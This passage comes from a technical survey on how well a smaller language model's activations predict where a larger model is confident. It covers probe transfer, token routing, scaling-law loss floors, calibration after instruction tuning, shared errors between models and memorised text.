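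Early versions of Pythia show more clearly that a probe can do very well on familiar text while relying on cues that hardly work elsewhere. The developers released copies of the model from different points in its training. A linear probe on the copy from step 9,000 of 143,000 scored 0.91 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.86 for a probe on the same layer of the finished model. But on code the early copy's probe scored 0.57, close to guessing, while the finished model's scored 0.75. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that a weaker target model leaves more obvious knowledge gaps in the test set, which would explain the high Wikipedia score.

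### From balanced tests to running text

The scores so far come from data with a gap between the classes. Without the gap, and with a cutoff at 1 bit, the linear probe for LLaMA 7B and 65B had an AUROC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 75%. Moving the cutoff to 0.5 or 0.2 bits made little difference. Most of the drop comes from borderline cases, because accuracy was about 50% near the cutoff and much higher away from it. When Ahdritz and colleagues took a non-linear probe trained without the gap and tested it only on clear cases, its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%.

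The classes were still balanced in these tests, but knowledge gaps are rarer in real text. Suppose gaps make up 5% of the positions in the band, and a probe is right 75% of the time on each class. It would correctly flag 3.75% of the positions in the band and wrongly flag 23.75%, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. AUROC doesn't depend on how common each class is, so it doesn't reflect this problem.

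To get closer to practical use, Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes to predict the larger model's entropy as a number, and tested them on Wikipedia text without balancing the classes. Using the smaller model's own entropy as the prediction gave a mean squared error of 0.39. A linear probe barely improved on this, at 0.37, while a non-linear probe reached 0.29.

They then used the predictions to flag positions where the larger model would be confident, with 1 bit of entropy as the cutoff. The non-linear probe's flags were correct 70% of the time, but it found only 14% of the positions where the larger model was confident. The linear probe found 2%. Giving the rare low-entropy positions more weight in training and adding a penalty for predictions that were too low raised the non-linear probe's share to 27%, but then half of its flags were wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that these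 predictors needed more work before anyone could use them on unbalanced text.

### What the probe may be reading

The experiments show that a small model's activations contain information about where a larger model would be confident. Ahdritz and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the small model has internal representations of different types of uncertainty. This interpretation goes beyond what the experiments show, because a model computes its activations from the text, so they can carry any clue the text contains.

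One such clue is the kind of word that comes next. In the passages examined, the larger model's advantage tended to be on dates, people and technical vocabulary. A probe could score well by recognising that a name is due, for example after "the 36 members of the Landtag of the". The target's own predictions can also reveal this. When it was uncertain about Oppenheimer's supervisor, its top guesses were all first names, which shows that a person's name was expected. None of the baselines tests this, because each uses only a single entropy value or the preceding token. A stronger baseline would be a classifier that receives the target's most likely tokens and their probabilities.

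Recognising that a sentence calls for a name may be much of what we mean by knowing what is knowable. Someone who has never heard of Vänern can still tell from the form of "the largest lake in ___" that a particular place belongs in the blank. But this ability would not be enough to predict the labels. Anastas Ngjela's date of death, for instance, is labelled "aleatoric-like" because LLaMA 30B had not learned it. To get such cases right, a probe has to separate the facts that the larger model has learned from those it hasn't, perhaps by how well known the subject is. It is then predicting what another model has learned, which is not quite the same as what is knowable.

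Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on each layer of Pythia 1.4B to estimate how well simple cues alone could separate the two classes. After the first layer, a model has combined information from all the tokens in the context but has done little processing, so they treat that layer's score as a rough upper limit on what shallow cues can achieve. They found that the first layer already held enough information to tell the classes apart. The middle layers did better, so deeper processing helps, but part of the probes' success requires very little of it.

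There is also some evidence that a probe can predict one model's errors from a different model's activations. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's statements were correct. They also ran one model's statements through a second model and applied probes to the second model's activations. If this works, the probe is detecting something about the statement that any capable model's activations would reflect, rather than a signal of doubt found only in the model that wrote it.

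If models do represent missing knowledge separately from open choices, a probe for one should be poor at detecting the other. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions and used them to predict wrong answers to difficult science questions. In three of 12 combinations of model, test and probe position, the AUROC was below 0.5, worse than guessing. This is consistent with separate representations but only weak evidence for them, because ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers to easy questions also fell below 0.5 in three of the 12. The change of question set may have caused the low scores in both cases.

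Labels created independently of a larger model would make a better test. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to create some from Wikidata, a public database of facts, by writing prompts that ask about facts in both directions. "Stockholm is located in" has one answer if the answer must be a country, while "Sweden is home to" has many. They could not write a diverse enough set of prompts, and the models often didn't respond to them as expected.

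Even if the representation is real, the model might not use it to make predictions. Researchers could test this by altering the relevant activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, but these experiments only read the activations. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest why a model might develop such a representation. When it lacks a fact, it should rely more on anything earlier in the text that supplies the answer. Their separate test with hints in the prompt is based on the same idea.

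### How well uncertainty probes transfer

The results on code show that the probe doesn't rely entirely on patterns specific to Wikipedia. It may still rely on cues that many kinds of text share, such as being in the middle of a long number or an unusual name. Later research has examined transfer more closely, mostly for probes that predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct. The method is the same, though these probes don't predict a larger model's entropy.

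Much of this work is discouraging. Srey and colleagues compared probes on seven question sets, including trivia, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The probes did clearly worse on sets they weren't trained on, especially when the type of task changed too. Probes with more capacity generally transferred worse. Probes trained on these sets still gave some useful signal on individual claims in long generated texts about cities, films and other subjects, but several combinations of probe and subject were close to chance.

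*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared the weights of linear probes trained on different tasks. Most pairs pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 (identical directions give 1 and perpendicular ones 0), and only probes with similar directions transferred. These differences are some evidence against a single general signal for "I don't know this", but they don't rule one out, because each probe uses whatever works best on its own training set, which may be a local shortcut. The results do show that training on a single task is a poor way to find a general signal.

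Probes can also become unreliable when the difficulty of the questions changes. Hager and colleagues trained probes on questions that nearly every model answers correctly, then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 25% of these right, and one of its probes gave confidence estimates that were off by 73 percentage points on average. The probe's training data contained almost no failures, so it kept predicting success.

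Two other studies are more positive. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained small non-linear probes only on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, and these probes beat conventional ones in five of six tests on other question sets. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) also trained on TriviaQA. On other sets, its probes did 5 to 16 percentage points worse than probes trained on those sets, but still 20 to 30 points better than methods based on the model's output probabilities. By contrast, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that on unfamiliar data, with one exception, no probe beat the probability the model gave its own answer.

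The results probably differ partly because some studies tested larger changes than others. The two positive studies moved from one set of factual questions to another, which is a smaller change than going from trivia to multiple choice or to claims in a long text. Ahdritz and colleagues changed the subject and style of the text but kept the same task, which was to predict a larger model's entropy at the next token. Their good transfer scores are therefore compatible with the poor ones elsewhere, and don't show that the probes would work on a different task.

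The baseline a probe is compared with matters at least as much. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) tested four models on multiple-choice questions of the same kind as in training. For Qwen3 8B, a probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.83, far above the 0.65 from the model's highest output probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores were almost the same, at 0.811 and 0.809. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which studies models' sensitivity to misleading shortcuts in physics problems, adding activations to a combination of other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The confidence interval for that gain was from just below zero to 0.137.

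Ahdritz and colleagues reported transfer only for balanced tests within a single entropy band, where the target's own entropy is almost useless. It is therefore unclear how much their probes would add to the target's full set of probabilities on new kinds of text. For larger public models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement among several similar models predicted KL(r||q) better than a linear probe of this type did.

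### Passing difficult tokens to the larger model

A predictor of the larger model's confidence can be useful even if that model is a poor substitute for the truth. In token-level routing, a small model writes most of a response and a larger one supplies individual tokens. The router only needs to predict whether using the larger model would improve the response. If neither model can give Ngjela's date of death, it is wrong to label the uncertainty "aleatoric-like", but the label still leads to the right decision because the larger model could not have helped. However, if the larger model is confident and wrong, the router will pass it the token and get the wrong answer back.

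The simplest routers use entropy. *TokenRouter* (2026), a system for running combinations of models efficiently, supports five routing methods. One of them, R-Stitch, switches to the larger model whenever the small model's entropy is high, and switches back when the larger model's entropy is low. But a small model's entropy is also high when several continuations would do equally well, so this rule also uses the larger model when it isn't needed.

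In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small model needs help from a larger one. They took 7.6 million tokens of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to mathematics, coding and general questions, and checked at each position whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have chosen the same token. It chose a different one at 10.8% of positions. At each of these, they had the larger model continue from both tokens to the end of the sentence, and a third model judged whether the results differed in substance. They did at 4.9% of all positions, fewer than half of those where the two models chose differently. The rest were variations such as "let us" for "let's".

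They used these judgements to train a router, a 56-million-parameter network that takes as input the small model's activations, its 100 highest output scores and the token it chose. The router sends a token to the larger model when the predicted risk is above a threshold, which the user sets to fit their budget. Such a router can therefore be useful even if its predictions aren't well calibrated, as long as it ranks the riskiest tokens highest.

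Across tests of mathematics, coding and science, the combination answered 46% of problems correctly, compared with 50% for the larger model alone and 10% for the small one. The larger model supplied 11 to 15% of the tokens. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it supplied 12.4%, so the average number of parameters in use per token was about 1.5 + 0.06 + 0.124 × 32 ≈ 5.5 billion. The combination generated text 2.8 times as fast as the larger model alone.

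Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of label. When Fu and colleagues trained the router to pass on every token where the models differed, accuracy on AIME fell from 55% to 40%, a drop of nine problems out of only 60, even though the larger model then supplied slightly more of the tokens. Removing the output scores from the router's inputs lowered accuracy to 47%, and leaving it with only the activations lowered it to 42%. In principle, the activations determine the output scores, but the router is too small to compute them. This is another reason to compare any probe with a classifier that sees the model's full predictions.

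The "epistemic-like" label would be an imperfect guide for such a router. A router that followed it would send a token to the larger model when that model was certain of "let's", even though "let us" would do no harm. It would also keep a token with the small model when the larger one was undecided between two sound methods and the small one was about to choose an unsound one. *CITER* (2025) avoids these errors by basing its labels on correctness. It assigns a token to the small model if that model's prediction matches the reference answer, and to the larger model if only the larger model's prediction matches. When neither matches, the system completes the response from the small model's token and checks the final answer. If that answer is wrong, it assigns the token to the larger model, on the assumption that the larger model would have answered correctly.

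## Are larger models closer to the true probabilities?

A router only needs the larger model to do better than the small one. Measuring missing knowledge with the larger model's probabilities demands more, because the stand-in r takes the place of the true distribution p. Averaged over contexts, the assumption is

mean KL(p||r) ≪ mean KL(p||q).

We can use ordinary text to show that the stand-in is closer to the true probabilities than the target q is. Whether it is close enough depends on the floor, which nobody can measure directly.

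### What two losses can prove

Subtracting the stand-in's average log loss L(r) from the target's L(q) on the same text cancels the floor and gives

L(q) − L(r) = mean KL(p||q) − mean KL(p||r) ≤ mean KL(p||q).

The inequality holds because KL divergence is never negative. The target's loss minus the stand-in's is therefore a lower bound on the target's reducible loss. If the target's loss is 3.0 bits per token and the stand-in's is 2.4, at least 0.6 bits per token of the target's loss is reducible. The bound holds even if the stand-in's probabilities are poor, but it is then weak, or negative and therefore useless. The stand-in must not have memorised the text, though, because its loss would then be lower than prediction from the context could achieve.

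The bound applies to averages over many tokens and can fail badly at a single position. In the card prompt, the target correctly gives each suit 25%, but a bad stand-in might give hearts 97% and the other suits 1% each. If the next card is a heart, the target's loss is 2 bits and the stand-in's is 0.04, which looks like a knowledge gap of nearly 2 bits even though the target's probabilities are already correct. Over many deals, the stand-in's loss would average 5 bits and the difference would be −3 bits, consistent with the bound, but text contains only one deal per context.

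KL(r||q) avoids this noise because it doesn't use the token the author wrote. It is not a lower bound either: in the card example it is about 1.8 bits, and the right answer is zero. It weights the log ratio of the two predictions by the stand-in's own probabilities, whereas the loss difference weights it by what authors write. On average, the two agree if the stand-in is calibrated in a strong sense, so that wherever the two models make a given pair of predictions, tokens follow with the frequencies in r. In that case

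mean KL(p||q) = mean KL(p||r) + mean KL(r||q),

and the stand-in method underestimates the target's reducible loss by exactly the stand-in's own reducible loss. Anyone who has run both models can check whether mean KL(r||q) equals L(q) − L(r) on the same text. A clear mismatch would show that the stand-in's probabilities are off, although a match could also come from errors that cancel.

### What scaling laws add

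Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the losses of 66 checkpoints from public model families with the formula

L(N) = E + A(N/10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>−η</sup>,

where N is the number of parameters, E is the floor, A is the reducible loss of a model with a billion parameters, and η sets how quickly that loss falls with size. The floor depends on the text and not on the model, so any fall in loss is an equal fall in mean KL divergence from the truth. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a law with the same property, in which more parameters and data shrink the loss above the floor and leave the floor itself unchanged.

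This is good evidence that larger models are closer to the true probabilities, but much weaker evidence that they are close. The fitted η was 0.191 for Pythia, 0.222 for Qwen2.5 and 0.313 for Delphi. With the Qwen2.5 value, a model ten times as large has 10<sup>−0.222</sup>, or 60%, of the reducible loss, and cutting that loss to a tenth would take about 32,000 times the parameters. The Delphi value gives about 1,600 times, but the larger Delphi models also had far more training data. In the original experiments, the stand-in, LLaMA 65B, had roughly nine times the parameters of the target, LLaMA 7B. If that family improved at Qwen2.5's rate, the stand-in would still have had about 60% of the target's reducible loss. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models also have knowledge gaps, which add errors to the labels.

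Loss also depends on more than model size. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives a law in which the bottleneck, either model size or training data, determines the reducible loss, so increasing the other far beyond it doesn't help. On the recent web text that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used, Delphi models with 3.4 billion parameters and a pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion had the same average loss, 0.492 nats per byte. DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base both have 671 billion parameters, but V3.1 had a slightly higher loss (0.374 against 0.366). Measured loss is therefore a better guide to choosing a stand-in than parameter count.

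### How large is the stand-in's own gap?

For this text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor at 0.317 nats per byte and consider values from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible. Subtracting these values from a model's loss gives estimates of its reducible loss. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi rows are averages over several training runs.

| Model | Log loss (nats per byte) | Reducible loss, floor at 0.317 | Range over plausible floors |
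|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 0.915 | 0.597 | 0.581–0.654 |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.665 | 0.348 | 0.331–0.405 |
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.588 | 0.271 | 0.254–0.328 |
| DataDecide C4, 598 million | 0.547 | 0.230 | 0.214–0.287 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.129 | 0.113–0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.061–0.135 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.023 | 0.007–0.080 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.016 | 0–0.074 |

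The lower end of each range is the model's loss minus DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss. This is the lower bound derived above, and it does not depend on any curve fitting.

The stand-in's gap is larger relative to that of a stronger target. Qwen2.5-72B's reducible loss is 29% of that of the 405-million-parameter Pythia models, but 60% of that of the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the figures are 6% and 13%. If the floor is really 0.260, those two figures rise to 22% and 40%, so even the best model in the table might be a rather rough substitute for the true probabilities when the target is strong.

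In the experiments, the stand-ins were often not much better than the largest targets. By the fitted law, Qwen2.5-72B has about a third of the reducible loss of its smallest target, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but 70% of that of its largest, Qwen2.5-14B. If the Delphi trend continues, Delphi 25B would have about 74% of the reducible loss of the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models. Even with a well-calibrated stand-in, KL(r||q) would capture only about a quarter to a third of these largest targets' reducible loss.

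Qwen tokens averaged about 4.8 bytes on this text, so the reducible loss of the stand-in, Qwen2.5-72B, is roughly 0.54 bits per token, the unit used for the labels. For comparison, the labelling procedure counts a stand-in as confident when its entropy is below 0.2 bits.

### Why the floor is uncertain

No model can have an expected loss below the floor, so any model's expected loss is an upper bound on it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) applies this at each context length, where a model's loss given n preceding tokens is an upper bound on the entropy of the next token given those n tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set their upper bound at the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the lowest they measured on the recent text.

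Anything below the cap is an extrapolation. They used the average losses of 28 groups of similar models from five families, and modeled each loss as the floor plus two terms that shrink as models grow. One term is the loss that pooling a group's predictions would save, which they fitted separately, and the other is the remaining reducible loss. All the families share one floor, but each has its own coefficients for how large the remaining loss is and how fast it shrinks. They tried different floors, refitted these coefficients for each, and kept every floor whose squared error was at most about 26% above the lowest. Before the cap, the floors they kept ranged from 0.260 to 0.352.

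The range is wide because curves with very different floors predict nearly the same losses at the sizes people have trained. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 0.517 and one with 10 billion has a loss of 0.438. A curve with a floor of 0.317 fits both losses, and so does a curve with a floor of 0.260 and a slower rate of improvement. At 100 billion parameters, the first predicts a loss of 0.390 and the second predicts 0.383. The floors differ by 0.057, but the predictions differ by only 0.007, even at ten times the size of the larger model. The largest models in the real fit had about 15 billion parameters.

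Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat their range as a sensitivity test, not a full confidence interval, because it leaves out errors in the formula and the choice of texts. A better fit would still only show where these model families are heading if their trends continue. If these models cannot learn some regularities in the text at any size, the true floor is lower than the curve's limit, and every stand-in is further from the truth than the table suggests.

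The floor also changes with the text and the amount of context. For C4, an older collection of web pages, the same method gave 0.385. For the character-level models, which see at most 512 bytes of context, the working value was 0.411 nats per byte. Under those short-context settings, Kimi-K2-Base became the best stand-in, with a loss of 0.442 against 0.473 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lower loss on the recent text. A model that is closer to the true probabilities on one kind of text may therefore not be closer on another.

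### From a good average to a single context

A low average loss only loosely limits the error in any one context. If the stand-in's mean KL divergence from p is 0.54 bits per token, the divergence could still be 10 bits at as many as 5% of positions. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens differ by at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. A mean of 0.54 bits therefore allows an average difference of up to 43 percentage points. These are worst cases, but the average loss alone does not rule them out.

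Calibration gives a better guarantee where the stand-in is confident. Across all the contexts where a calibrated stand-in gives its top token at least 97%, that token must follow at least 97% of the time, so its true probability can be below 70% in at most one in ten of them. Underestimates near 100% are too small to offset many large overestimates. Calibration gives no such guarantee when the stand-in gives four tokens 25% each, as the lake prompt showed.

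Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the probability that models gave their top token with how often that token came next. They grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the differences, a measure called expected calibration error. The error was 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for Pythia models and 0.6 to 1.3 for Qwen2.5 models. It was about 0.8 points lower for Qwen2.5-72B than for the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but there was no clear difference between the 14-billion and 72-billion versions.

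These results are very good, but they cover all positions. "Epistemic-like" labels come only from positions where the target's predictions are uncertain, which are probably harder than average. A stand-in calibrated overall could still be overconfident on them. Researchers could check this by counting how often the stand-in's top token at the labelled positions is the one the author wrote.

### Why the stand-in should be a base model

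All this calibration evidence comes from base models, which developers train only to predict text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why such training tends to produce calibration. Correcting miscalibrated probabilities lowers log loss, and they prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction can lower its loss. They then assume that training finds the corrections that are easy for the model to learn.

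In over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, researchers tested calibration by drawing 50 answers per question and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Evidence that a larger model is closer to the true probabilities than a smaller one therefore has to come from log loss, not calibration.

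Most widely used models are further trained to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. Unlike log loss, this reward doesn't penalise a model for giving 100% to one of four equally common continuations, and if one continuation scores slightly higher than the others, always choosing it earns the highest reward. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses.

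In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the base models with a plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned models with both that prompt and their usual chat format. The table gives expected calibration error in percentage points, calculated over all four answer options.

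| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 22 | 25 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but made the models' probabilities worse. Most of the decline in the probabilities came from the training rather than the chat format.

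In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one answer label, whatever the question. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, varied more. gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all their probability on one label, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely kept or improved on the calibration of their base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this variation but could not test it. They also warn that calibration error can fail to reveal the problem, because a model scores well if its constant confidence matches its average accuracy.

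Multiple-choice questions have one right answer, so these tests don't show what happens to open choices, which matter more for a stand-in. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares models' outputs with specified target distributions using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Instruction-tuned models were further from the targets than their base versions, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were also unreliable, and all failed both targets with five options. Further training on code that contained no instructions did not make sampling worse.

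Whether further training brings a model closer to the true probabilities depends on the kind of training. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 12 models on known mathematical distributions also improved their sampling from unfamiliar ones. But ordinary instruction tuning tends to narrow distributions, and a stand-in narrowed this way would put nearly all its probability on one token at some positions where writers have a real choice. The labelling procedure would then count the smaller model's justified uncertainty as missing knowledge.

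### Which models reveal their probabilities?

Computing entropy or KL(r||q) exactly requires the probability of every token. Anyone with enough hardware can get these probabilities from a model with public weights, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did to score Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

Commercial services reveal much less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that some return log probabilities for part of the vocabulary at each token of the response. OpenAI's service rejects requests for log probabilities from reasoning models, according to an error message that a user quotes in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but not when also requiring the output in a fixed data format. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* indicates that OpenAI provides them for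 only the 20 most likely tokens. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the user J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

Twenty probabilities are sometimes enough to tell that the model is nearly certain. If all the other tokens together have 0.1%, they add less than 0.03 bits to the entropy. Treating those other tokens as a single token also gives a lower bound on KL(r||q). But if a service returns probabilities only for its own responses, a researcher who wants to score an existing document has to send a separate request for each position, with the text up to that point.

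Even with complete access, commercial models would not be good stand-ins, because companies usually offer instruction-tuned versions. Such a model may contain much more knowledge than any public base model and still estimate less accurately how often each continuation occurs.

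## When does the larger model give the wrong answer about what is knowable?

The larger model can have a low average loss and still be wrong at particular tokens. It may lack a fact that the smaller model also lacks, or it may assign high probability to the next word only because it saw the passage in training. These two errors distort the measurement in opposite directions. In the table, there are two possible next tokens.

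| | Neither model has the fact | The stand-in has memorised the wording |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution p | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
| Target q | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Stand-in r | 50% and 50% | 99% and 1% |
| True gap, KL(p\|\|q) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Measured gap, KL(r\|\|q) | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

The entropy labels fail in the same way. With four equally likely tokens instead of two, the target's entropy would reach the 2-bit minimum, and the procedure would wrongly label both the first position "aleatoric-like" and the second "epistemic-like".

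### Gaps that both models share

Two models trained on similar text will often lack the same facts, because facts that the text rarely mentions are hard for both to learn. They can also learn the same mistake. If both give Norway 97% and Sweden 1% after the lake prompt, and give every other continuation the same probability as each other, KL(r||q) is zero although the target's true gap is 6.6 bits.

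Most of the evidence on shared gaps comes from tests with answer keys, because running text has none. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for these links. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement connecting them.

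Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option attracts any reader. Open-ended problems avoid this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Those were only 17 of 330 problems, and a few may have faulty answer keys. When models had to write out answers to the graduate science questions in GPQA instead of choosing from a list, every model failed on 12.7% of them, so no model in the pool could have supplied the right answers to those questions.

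Evidence about models' probabilities is harder to interpret than evidence about their chosen answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But an outcome that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster an error in the same direction, so even forecasters who knew the true probabilities would have correlated errors. The difference from humans is therefore more informative than the 0.77 itself. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found a strong correlation between the losses of a 37-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter model on the same examples. Shared gaps in the models' knowledge would produce this correlation, but so would text that could reasonably continue in several ways, which raises any model's loss.

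In an experiment that closely resembles the stand-in method, Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This grading overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same developer, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it counted their correct answers as wrong wherever the key was wrong. KL(r||q) has the same bias, since a target's measured gap shrinks when it shares the stand-in's errors and grows when it is right where the stand-in is wrong.

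Taking the stand-in from a different model family may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on judging whether claims were true. With one type of probe reading the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

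The arithmetic explains why the benefit is so small. If two models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share accepted by both = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂)).

If each model has an error rate of 20%, both are wrong on 9.8% of questions when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and on 8.2% when it is 0.26. Halving both error rates at a correlation of 0.36 lowers the share to 4.2%. In this example, a more accurate stand-in therefore helps more than an equally accurate one whose errors are less correlated with the smaller model's.

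Taking a majority vote among several stand-in models does not reliably fix the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option, so that option often won the vote.

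Checking two models for contradictions can expose some of their shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues presented claims in opposite pairs, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the test. The check requires claims that have a clear opposite, and most next tokens in an article don't have one.

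### Text the larger model has memorised

When the larger model has memorised a passage, like the remark about Oppenheimer's oral exam, the target's justified uncertainty can look like missing knowledge. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much text 14 models had memorised from 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Even a 1% probability is strong evidence of memorisation, because it requires an average of about 91% per token.

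Passages at or above that 1% level covered 0.4% of the first Harry Potter book for Pythia 12B, 25% for LLaMA 65B and 91% for Llama 3.1 70B. Pythia 12B and LLaMA 65B were stand-ins in the original experiments. Most models had memorised very little of most books, and even Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. But real knowledge gaps are rare too, so a little memorised text can cause many wrong labels. If real gaps make up 5% of the positions in the entropy band and memorised wording makes up 1%, one in six "epistemic-like" labels is false.

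The problem gets worse as the stand-in grows relative to the target. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also counted passages that models could reproduce with small differences. For *The Great Gatsby*, the count was 240 for Llama 2 7B, 535 for the 13B version and 4,324 for the 70B version. Ahdritz and colleagues used the 7B model as a target and the 70B model as the stand-in. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) shows that accuracy at predicting the next word of popular books rises with model size regularly enough to estimate the size of an unknown model.

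Whether memorisation causes an error also depends on which texts the probabilities are meant to describe. If the texts are those on the web, and the web contains thousands of copies of a quotation, the familiar wording is the most likely continuation, and a smaller model that doesn't predict it has something to learn. The measurement is wrong when it is meant to capture what a writer could have written at that point.

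### Using newer text, and its limits

Testing on text written after both models were trained prevents most memorisation. Cooper and colleagues checked this with four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of them, no 50-token continuation had a probability as high as 10<sup>−15</sup>, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. In the later study of near-exact copies, the largest OLMo 2 model could reproduce at least 2.57% of passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but the rate was close to zero for Wikipedia passages newer than that data.

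Recently collected text can still be old, however. *Dated Data* (2024) notes that a 2023 download from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains many versions of documents from as far back as 2016. Researchers therefore have to establish when the text was written, as Ahdritz and colleagues did using article creation dates.

Newer text is also more likely to come from a language model. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. This covers pages of all ages, so the share among new pages is probably higher. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that over 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated. Such text reflects the style of the model that produced it, so a stand-in from the same family might predict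 it unusually well. The measured gap would then partly reflect the target's unfamiliarity with another model's style.

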